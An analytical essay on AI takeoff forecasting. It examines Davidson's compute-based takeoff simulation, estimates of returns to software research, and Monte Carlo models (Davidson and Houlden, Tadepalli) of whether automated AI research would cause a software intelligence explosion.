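A critic who examined the simulation's code traced part of this behaviour to the template. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, but doesn't change their mind about the easiest 20%. They raise the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which is the last column of the table. The requirement for 20% stays at 10^32, as intended. But the template also stretches below 20%, so the requirement for 6% falls about tenfold, even though the forecaster's view of those tasks hasn't changed. As a result, simulated investors wake up roughly 2.5 years earlier.

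The critic rewrote the code so that every requirement below 20% is a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement. With this change, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6 when AGI requires 10^39 FLOP and the FLOP gap is seven orders of magnitude.

The critic also tried the opposite case, in which AI reaches 20% at 10^32 FLOP and a new technique closes the rest of the gap almost immediately. In the original code, wake-up comes three years later than in the central case and full automation comes a little over a year earlier. In the revised code, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts less than a year in both versions. The template has a sizeable effect on dates and on the length of slow takeoffs, but little effect on the length of very fast ones.

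In comments on a draft of the critique, Davidson defended the template by arguing that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they probably are below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't justify the specific spacing in the code. The template makes the whole range below 20% half as wide as the gap, while Davidson expects the range from 1% to 20% to be at least about as wide as the gap. When the critic adjusted the revised code to match that view, full automation moved forward by a little over two years.

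A broader objection is that the trade-off comes from changing only the gap, which is a general weakness of one-at-a-time analysis. Whatever widens the gap in reality may also slow research in other ways. The critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, made it harder for AI to replace people in research, and removed the option of giving AI more time to think in place of more training. Takeoff was slower and AGI came later, even though the AGI requirement stayed the same. Davidson's trade-off therefore correctly describes his equations when only the gap changes, but it is a poor guide for a forecaster whose reasons for expecting a slow takeoff are also reasons to expect slow research.

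The same problem affects Davidson's conclusion that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. He found it difficult to get such a long takeoff in the simulation unless AGI took at least 10^38 FLOP. The critic's counterexample is a world in which AI automates the easy tasks, then lacks good training data for the harder ones, and investors lose interest. Takeoff could then be long even if the compute requirement were modest. The simulation can't represent this directly, because its inputs to AI development include compute and software but not data.

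### Two meanings of starting compute

The starting level of compute can mean either the size of the largest training run when the simulation begins (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022) or the gap between that run and the AGI training requirement (11.5 orders of magnitude in the central case). By one estimate, the leading AI systems of late 2024 had reached about 10^27 effective FLOP, some 300 times the largest run of 2022, and later systems have probably gone well beyond that.

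A short distance tends to make takeoff fast, because it rules out a wide FLOP gap and because the largest training run usually still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins.

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how much larger the largest training run could have been using the chips that existed in 2022. The world's stand-alone graphics chips could then have performed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or about 2 × 10^29 with other processors included, such as those in phones. Davidson assumes that a single training run could realistically use about 10% of this, which is three to four orders of magnitude more than the largest run at the time. He expected this room for growth to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's total computation grew only about fivefold.

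After wake-up, Davidson expects the world's stock of chips to grow at 22% a year, limited by how fast factories can expand. He expects the share used by the largest run to grow at 75% a year. Spending on the largest run therefore grows at 97% a year until the share reaches its maximum, and at 22% after that. These are continuous rates, so the run's budget first multiplies by 2.6 each year and then by 1.25. The 75% is very uncertain. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson guesses that the share would grow tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%, and he finds anything from 55% to 450% conceivable.

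The effect on takeoff is easy to calculate if we leave out AI's own contribution. If FLOP per dollar grows at 25% a year and software efficiency at 31%, effective compute grows at 153% a year while the share is rising, and a gap of two orders of magnitude takes three years to cross. Once the share has reached its maximum, growth is 78% and the same gap takes 5.9 years. If the share starts one order of magnitude below its maximum, it can keep rising just long enough for the three-year crossing.

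With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the same room reduces the crossing from 11.8 years to 8.9. The saving is about three years in either case, which is half of the shorter crossing but only a quarter of the longer one, so unused room has a larger proportional effect when the gap is narrow. Davidson describes an extreme case in which one developer buys most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year, makes its largest run 100 times bigger and crosses a gap of two orders of magnitude almost at once.

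The effect of a short distance to AGI on takeoff speed depends on why it is short. If AGI takes less compute than expected, developers still have room to devote more of the world's chips to training. If the distance is short because they have already done this, less of that room is left. Davidson points out that scaling up training runs early could therefore prevent the fastest takeoffs. He doesn't recommend it, because it might also draw investors' attention sooner and bring AGI forward by many years.

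A large FLOP gap may also be easier to close than the simulation implies. The simulation multiplies physical compute by software efficiency, so a better algorithm helps by the same factor at any scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that largely replaced it, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If that pattern continued, a similar improvement measured at 10^24 FLOP would be worth about 150 times more at 10^36 FLOP, so a single new design could shrink the gap by about two orders of magnitude. This figure is only a rough indication, because the reviewer extrapolated across 12 orders of magnitude from one pair of designs.

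### Kokotajlo's settings

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who gave Davidson feedback on the report, tried settings closer to his own views. He lowered the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, reduced the gap from 10,000 to 100, and raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he considered more consistent with the evidence. In his simulation, AI can automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Progress then accelerates almost without limit in mid-2028.

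The lower requirement cuts the distance from the largest training run of 2022 to AGI from 11.5 orders of magnitude to five. The narrower gap follows from the lower requirement, because a gap of 10,000 would have put AI that can do 20% of tasks at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, only ten times the compute of that run. Narrowing the gap on its own would delay AGI, so Kokotajlo's early date comes from the other two changes.

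His settings also show how strongly the template affects the early milestones. The critic started from these settings and raised the AGI requirement to 10^33 FLOP and the gap to 100,000. AI that can do 20% of tasks then requires 10^28 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^27, so the start and end of takeoff both require more compute. But the requirement for 6% falls by almost two-thirds, and investor "wake-up" comes earlier.

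A later update of the simulation used the FLOP gap to infer the AGI requirement from what AI could already do. It assumed that the leading systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that automating 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1%. This gives an AGI requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. That change alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to 2032. The 2.5% is a judgement within a range of 1% to 10%, and converting it into an AGI requirement depends on how the template spaces tasks below the 20% level, where it has the least support.

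## How do returns to software research change the speed of takeoff?

The effect of returns to software research, r, is easiest to see at the end of takeoff, when AI does all the software research. If the stock of chips is fixed, only better software can increase research effort.

### The threshold at r = 1

By definition, software efficiency doubles r times when cumulative research input doubles. For efficiency to double once, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. The length of each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

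2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r, the returns to software research, is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the effect of these returns with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. There is one researcher at first, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. Suppose the next two take 6 and 18 papers. Two researchers need three months for the 6 papers and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows down. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite eight months from the start. The first case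 corresponds to an r of 0.63 and the second to an r of 1.71.

The differences add up over ten doublings, which together make software about 1,000 times more efficient:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total for ten doublings, in lengths of the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 |
| 1 | the same | 10 |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 5.8 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 |

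If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take about two years at an r of 0.8 and a little over three months at an r of 2. Most of that difference comes from the low end of the range. Raising r from 0.8 to 1 saves more than 14 months, while raising it from 1.25 to 2 saves only two and a half months.

The threshold matters more if we ask how much software improves in a fixed time. If the first doubling takes one month, the first year contains about 7 doublings at an r of 0.8, 12 at 1 and 21 at 1.1. Above about 1.14, the equation produces infinitely many doublings within the year. Over five years, this happens above about 1.02. Progress in a given period is therefore most sensitive to r just above the threshold, where a difference of a few hundredths can change the result from fast progress to something physically impossible.

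Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in 300 days. They think this may be similar to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, counting better hardware and higher spending as well as software.

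The threshold for r is 1 if only software grows. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) analyzes an economy in which better technology also pays for more capital, and more capital leads to more research. Growth then accelerates if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. With an exponent of 0.4, any r above 0.6 is enough. The Full Takeoff Model has similar loops through hardware and spending, and AI does only part of the research for most of the takeoff, so nothing abrupt happens in the model when r passes 1. That may be why r ranked only fourth in Davidson's ranking.

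### Why the stepping-on-toes penalty changes little

Economists call the parallelisation penalty the "stepping on toes" effect. To separate it from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, Erdil and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is the current research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a smaller λ means researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Returns to research are r = λ/β.

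When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the left-hand side is constant, which requires λ times the growth of I to equal β times the growth of A. Therefore

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of I

Historical data then determine the ratio r but not its two parts, λ and β, and more data may not help much. Erdil and colleagues had 67 annual figures for US productivity, but productivity and research input were closely correlated. For estimating λ and β separately, the data were equivalent to only about three independent observations, though r was much easier to estimate.

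Once r is set to fit the history, λ affects how sharply AI progress accelerates or slows, but not which of the two happens. If AI does all the research and chips are held fixed, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter whenever r is above 1. A lower λ makes the acceleration or slowdown more gradual. With λ at 0.3, ten doublings take 12.8 times as long as the first at an r of 0.8 and 6.5 times as long at an r of 2, compared with 24.6 and 3.3 in the table, where λ is 1. When r is close to 1, λ hardly matters because progress barely accelerates or slows.

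The threshold for accelerating software progress is r = 1 only if r already includes the parallelization penalty, λ. Davidson's 2023 equations apply r to research input after the penalty, so their threshold is λ × r = 1. If r is 1.25, software progress accelerates on fixed chips only if λ is above 0.8. A modeller who takes r from one paper and λ from another could therefore count the penalty twice and predict a slowdown instead of acceleration.

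### Estimates from past software progress

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The first four rows of the table give the median and the range that contains 90% of the probability. For chess, they report a best fit of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The last column is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

| Software | r | 90% range | Growth rates divided |
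| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Stockfish (a chess engine) | 0.83 | – | 2.4 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logical solvers excludes values below 1. The range for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five to leading AI, runs from below 1 to above it. Each doubling would take 16% longer than the last at the low end of that range and 33% less time at the high end.

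Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers publish how many test games they run each day and how strong each version is, so Erdil and colleagues could fit the whole equation to 255 data points. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. The shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. It fails because it uses the growth of current research instead of the growth of accumulated research. If the developers had run the same number of tests every day, the engine would still have improved as the results piled up, but the shortcut would have required dividing by zero. The shortcut works when research input has been growing steadily for a long time, which is unlikely in a young field.

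The other four estimates each combine a single average rate of progress with a count of authors who published on the subject. The figure for logical solvers is especially weak because its two-year doubling time comes from a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues considered values of r from 0.03 to 37 plausible, so even one observation narrowed the range considerably. But they couldn't check whether the equation fits with only one observation.

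The estimate of r depends as much on the choice of input as on the method. For a chess engine, research input could mean the people who build leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow group often grows much faster, and if it grows twice as fast, using it makes the estimate of r about half as large. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from other fields, and counting only an AI company's own staff and chips misses the research it borrowed from outside.

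They recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a reply to them, accepts that the data and models are flawed but doubts that experiments in the next year or two can settle the question. AI probably can't do the whole research process yet, so an experiment would show diminishing returns even if a later system that could do the whole process would keep accelerating. This is a serious problem for any direct test, though experiments with human researchers could still show how much past progress depended on people and how much on computation.

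### Davidson's 1.25 and later adjustments

In 2023, Davidson halved an estimate of 2.5 for r, the returns to software research, to get a central value of 1.25, with a range from 0.8 to 5. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, this halving doubles the time that ten doublings of software take, from 2.9 to 5.8 times the length of the first doubling. Across his range, that multiple falls from 24.6 at r = 0.8 to 2.3 at r = 5. Halving the estimate is well within the error of the data, because r is a ratio of growth rates and would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 if research input grew twice as fast as in Davidson's shaky estimate.

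The later papers start from the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it by judgement. Eth and Davidson raise it for two reasons. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and new capabilities can be worth more than lower costs. Each might double r, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then halve this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computation to experiment with every year and AI working on a fixed stock of chips would not. The first ten doublings together take 3.3 times as long as the first one if r is 2, and 1,023 times as long if r is 0.5.

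Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put a number on each adjustment:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computation for experiments | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
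| Easier improvements already found before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The increases and reductions nearly cancel, so the final estimate of 1.2 is close to the first figure, but it depends on judgements that could easily move it across the threshold. To account for the effect of capability, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 2. Small machine learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, which would make the final estimate 1.02, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, which would make it 1.5.

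They also check what happens if only the cost of running AI counts, not its capability. They reduce the 1.4 to about 1, because training efficiency grows faster than running efficiency, and then raise it to between 1 and 2 for other ways of making AI cheaper to run. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this check leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together reduce r by 70%. With those included, r would be between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration on fixed chips therefore relies heavily on more capable AI being better at research, and not merely cheaper. (Tadepalli's model gives efficiency and capability separate rates of return.)

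### Davidson and Houlden's Monte Carlo analysis

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's chips don't increase after that. The equations are

growth rate of software = constant × (research input)^λ × software^(−β)

research input = (AI labour)^α × (computation for experiments)^(1 − α)

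AI labour grows in proportion to software, while computation for experiments stays fixed. The exponents in the second equation make the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation equal to 1, an assumption that could matter a great deal. Combining the equations gives

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p = λα and r = λα/β. This is the same formula as before, with p in place of λ because extra AI labour now has to share a fixed amount of experimental computation. Davidson and Houlden draw r and p separately instead of drawing λ, α and β, since the historical evidence is about r.

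They drew four inputs:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The distribution for the distance is uniform and the others are log-uniform. About 58% of the draws for r are therefore above 1.

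Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up on several kinds of evidence. Researchers' estimates of how much such AI would speed up progress overall implied a factor of about 10 for software, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement implied a factor of 28. The simulation's equations give 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

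They report the results as years of recent AI progress that the simulation compresses into a shorter period. They estimate that software accounts for about half of recent progress, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. The table includes two variants. One allows for the time it takes to train each new AI system. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before it can do all of the research itself.

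| Result | Main run | With retraining | Gradual start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously. Retraining makes almost no difference, because developers can use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

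The one-year results are weaker evidence about acceleration than they seem, because they would be almost the same if software progress stayed at its initial faster rate. At that constant rate, three years of overall progress within a year would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. The distribution for the speed-up gives these probabilities of 60% and 17%, compared with the published 57% and 18%. The close match is partly luck, because runs that accelerate offset runs that slow down. Over four months, the difference is much larger. At a constant rate, the probability of three years' progress would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

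### How limits cut off the acceleration

If r stayed above 1 for ever, software would become infinitely efficient in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by subtracting a constant amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Acceleration stops earlier than that, as soon as r falls below 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens after a fraction

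1 − 1/r₀

of the distance, measured in doublings. An initial r of 2 allows acceleration for half of the distance, and 3.6 allows it for 72%. At the median of 1.2, acceleration lasts for only a sixth of the distance, or less than two years' worth of progress. With the other inputs also at their medians, software progress at its fastest is only about a third faster than at the start. Most of the speed in this central case comes from the initial jump, not from the feedback loop.

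The linear decline in r is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden note that returns could worsen much earlier, perhaps because large improvements need experiments too big for the available chips. Returns could also stay steady until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, and then even a modest initial r would produce a long acceleration.

Nobody knows how far AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that the initial AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, while a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years of learning. That leaves roughly 2 to 6 orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people. They add 4 to 10 more for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material, much more of it, and learning algorithms without the brain's physical constraints. Since effective compute for training has been growing about tenfold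 a year, they treat the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

The largest single item, up to five orders of magnitude, comes from applying a scaling rule for language models to the brain, which may follow a quite different one. In online comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

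The distance to the limit of software progress also affects r. The last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that software is now about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and will improve by three orders of magnitude before AI takes over the research. If the limit were six orders of magnitude away, r would fall to about 0.85, and if it were 16 away, r would fall only to 1.4. Returns therefore tend to be lower when the limit is closer. The Monte Carlo analysis draws the two independently, so it understates the probability of both very weak and very strong explosions.

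### Which inputs move the result most

Davidson and Houlden don't rank their inputs, but their equations are simple enough to test one input at a time. The table shows how many months the first three years' worth of progress takes when one input moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile and the others stay at their medians. The central case takes 7.3 months.

| Input | 25th and 75th percentiles | Months for three years of progress |
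| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.69 and 2.08 | 57 and 3.6 |
| Initial speed-up | 4 and 16 | 14.7 and 3.7 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.21 and 0.42 | 7.8 and 6.8 |
| Distance to the limits, in years | 8.5 and 13.5 | 7.9 and 7.1 |

This calculation counts eight software doublings as a year of overall progress, because Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of progress. They say they convert the distance to the limits into years at four doublings a year, but then even the most favourable run could not reach ten years of progress, so the published results presumably use a higher figure.

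Returns to software research (r) have the largest effect on the speed of takeoff, almost entirely because low values make progress slow. At the fast end of the range, r and the initial speed-up matter about equally. Doubling the initial speed-up halves the time regardless of the other inputs. The effect of r builds up over several doublings, so it is stronger over longer stretches of progress. The parallel-labour input has little influence here because the median r is close to 1, but it would matter more at an r of 3.

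The distance to the limits hardly affects the first three years of progress, but it can prevent progress from reaching ten years. In 40% of the draws, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so progress cannot reach ten years whatever the values of r and the initial speed-up. The gradual-start variant shows the same pattern. It raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moves the limit three years of progress further away. The probability of at least three years' progress within a year rises only from 57% to 59%, while the probability of at least ten rises from 18% to 32%.

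## Which inputs decide whether AI progress accelerates without more hardware?

Better software can add to research effort by letting the same chips run more AI researchers or by letting each AI do work it couldn't do before. Most estimates of r combine these two effects, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

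Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Compute here means the fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers.

### Why both have to improve

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit research output no matter how much AI labour there is. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, L human researchers can produce at most L × (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)). Output also can't exceed total labour, L + X, where X is the supply of AI labour in human equivalents. Greater efficiency raises X, and greater capability raises α.

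The table uses Tadepalli's equation for research output, with σ set to 0.61. Each figure gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

Output grows a great deal only when AI becomes more efficient and can also do more of the tasks. If AI can do only half the tasks, making it 100 times more efficient raises output by about a third, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, going from 90% to 99% automation adds almost nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

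Both limits also have to rise quickly, because each improvement in AI takes more research than the last. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the limit from human-only tasks doubles. A software intelligence explosion occurs in the model if and only if both returns exceed 1, and the lower of the two determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

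In this model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Eth and Davidson start from full automation, whereas Tadepalli's condition depends on how fast automation spreads, which is easier to observe today.

### How Tadepalli estimates the returns

Like r, both returns are ratios of growth rates if research input and technology have been growing steadily:

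efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input

capability returns = (k × s × growth in time horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research input)

The capability formula is longer because nobody has published a list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. The input s is the share of time horizon growth that comes from software rather than larger training runs.

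The input k, the tail index, describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. When the time horizon doubles, AI automates a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the remaining work. At k = 1.31, that is about 60%. This assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

Tadepalli's six inputs are as follows, with growth as continuous annual rates:

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
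| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency progress | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| Research input growth | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| Software share of that growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

The baseline efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, which means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is just above the doubling that acceleration requires. The baseline capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of research cuts the share of human-only tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit those tasks impose about 11-fold.

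The capability estimate rests on little evidence, although it appears to have a comfortable margin. Tadepalli fitted the tail index to just 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the index from 1.31 to 0.52.

### What the 200,000 draws show

The independent draws gave these returns:

| Returns | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
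| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The capability and efficiency returns both exceed 1 in 49% of draws, so an explosion occurs in about half of them. In 37% of draws only the capability returns exceed 1, in 7% only the efficiency returns do, and in the remaining 7% neither does.

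The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly historical. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and research input growth doesn't affect this comparison because it is the denominator of both ratios.

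The median capability returns (2.01) are much lower than the baseline (3.45) because the baseline values of k and σ are above the medians of their distributions. The median draw of σ is about 0.42, compared with a baseline of 0.61, and the median draw of k is about 0.99, compared with 1.31. Putting the medians of all the inputs into the formula gives capability returns of about 1.9, so the choice of distribution accounts for most of the drop.

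Because the output is a yes or no, a draw with returns of 1.07 counts as an explosion and one with 0.99 does not, but progress could look similar in both for a long time. If efficiency is the tighter constraint and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, ten doublings of efficiency take 8.2 times as long as the first doubling when returns are 1.07 and 10.3 times as long when they are 0.99.

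### Why efficiency progress dominates

Tadepalli's first-order Sobol indices for whether an explosion occurs are:

| Input | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | 0.11 |
| Tail index | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.02 |
| Software share | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency progress, learned together | 0.24 |

Efficiency progress has such a large index partly because the baseline is close to the threshold. With research input growing at 0.86 a year, efficiency progress only has to fall from 0.92 to below 0.86 to rule out an explosion. In the slowest fifth of draws, efficiency grows at less than about 0.65 a year, almost as low as the slowest research growth Tadepalli allows, so explosions essentially never occur. In the fastest fifth, they occur in 85% of draws.

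The capability inputs rarely change the answer on their own. If we move any one of them to the unfavourable end of its range and leave the others at their baselines, capability returns stay above 1.3. It takes a combination to bring them below 1. With k at 0.52 and σ at 0, for example, they fall to about 0.5. (The elasticity would matter more if it also covered computer experiments, which the model leaves out.)

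The 0.31 missing from the table comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. For instance, research growth of 1.15 a year rules out an explosion if efficiency grows at 1.0, but not if efficiency grows at 1.3. The other five inputs also interact with each other. Their separate indices add to 0.16, compared with 0.24 for all five together.

### Four estimates of efficiency progress

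Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli combined four of them, giving half the weight to the only one that measures how efficiently AI runs:

| What the estimate covers | Growth a year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running language models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
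| Compute to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The estimate for running costs comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the cost fell by a factor of about three a year.

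Rates vary widely around that average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, before any adjustment for hardware or competition. AI researchers may need models that achieve the highest scores, and efficiency at that level could be improving much faster than the average.

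Two of the training estimates agree fairly well with the running-cost estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) finds a halving time of nine months for image classification, but its 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to efficiency returns from 2.4 down to 0.4.

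The lowest estimate uses results from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained older language model designs with and without individual innovations, and found that most of the gains increased with the amount of compute. They account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency up to 2023, including a factor of 352 from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data. Removing both leaves a factor of only 2.6 over about 11 years, or a growth rate of 0.09 a year.

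If past gains depended on growing compute, they might largely stop when the stock of chips is fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests they might not. Growing compute gave researchers an incentive to look for algorithms that work best at large scale, which may be why they found them. With fixed chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and the figure of 0.09 could then be much too low.

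The weights matter because the baseline is close to the threshold. If all four estimates had equal weight, efficiency progress would be 0.79 a year and efficiency returns would fall to 0.92. Without the lowest estimate, efficiency returns would rise to 1.26.

Tadepalli's distribution is also narrower than the disagreement among the sources. Its width is an average of the sources' margins of error, and its range of 0.42 to 2.02 doesn't include 0.09. One could instead choose one source at random for each draw, in proportion to the weights. By a rough calculation, efficiency returns would then exceed 1 in about 57% of draws, compared with the published 56%. But more draws would lie far from the threshold, so the index for efficiency progress would rise from 0.45 to somewhat above 0.5.

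The index for research input growth, 0.11, depends even more on the chosen range. The baseline growth rate of 0.86 comes from total staff at leading AI companies. If experimental compute counts as research input, the growth rate is 1.15 and efficiency returns are 0.8. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow at only about 23% a year, which would give efficiency returns of 4 or more. Tadepalli's range excludes that case, so the index doesn't show that research input is well measured or has little influence.

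The growth rates also come from different periods. Tadepalli divides efficiency progress, measured partly over 2012–2023, by staff growth since late 2022. If research input grew more slowly in the earlier period, the resulting estimate understates the returns to research.

### Is progress accelerating already?

Tadepalli's condition describes what eventually happens as AI keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for whether progress is accelerating at a given moment, with human labour and compute fixed:

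return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

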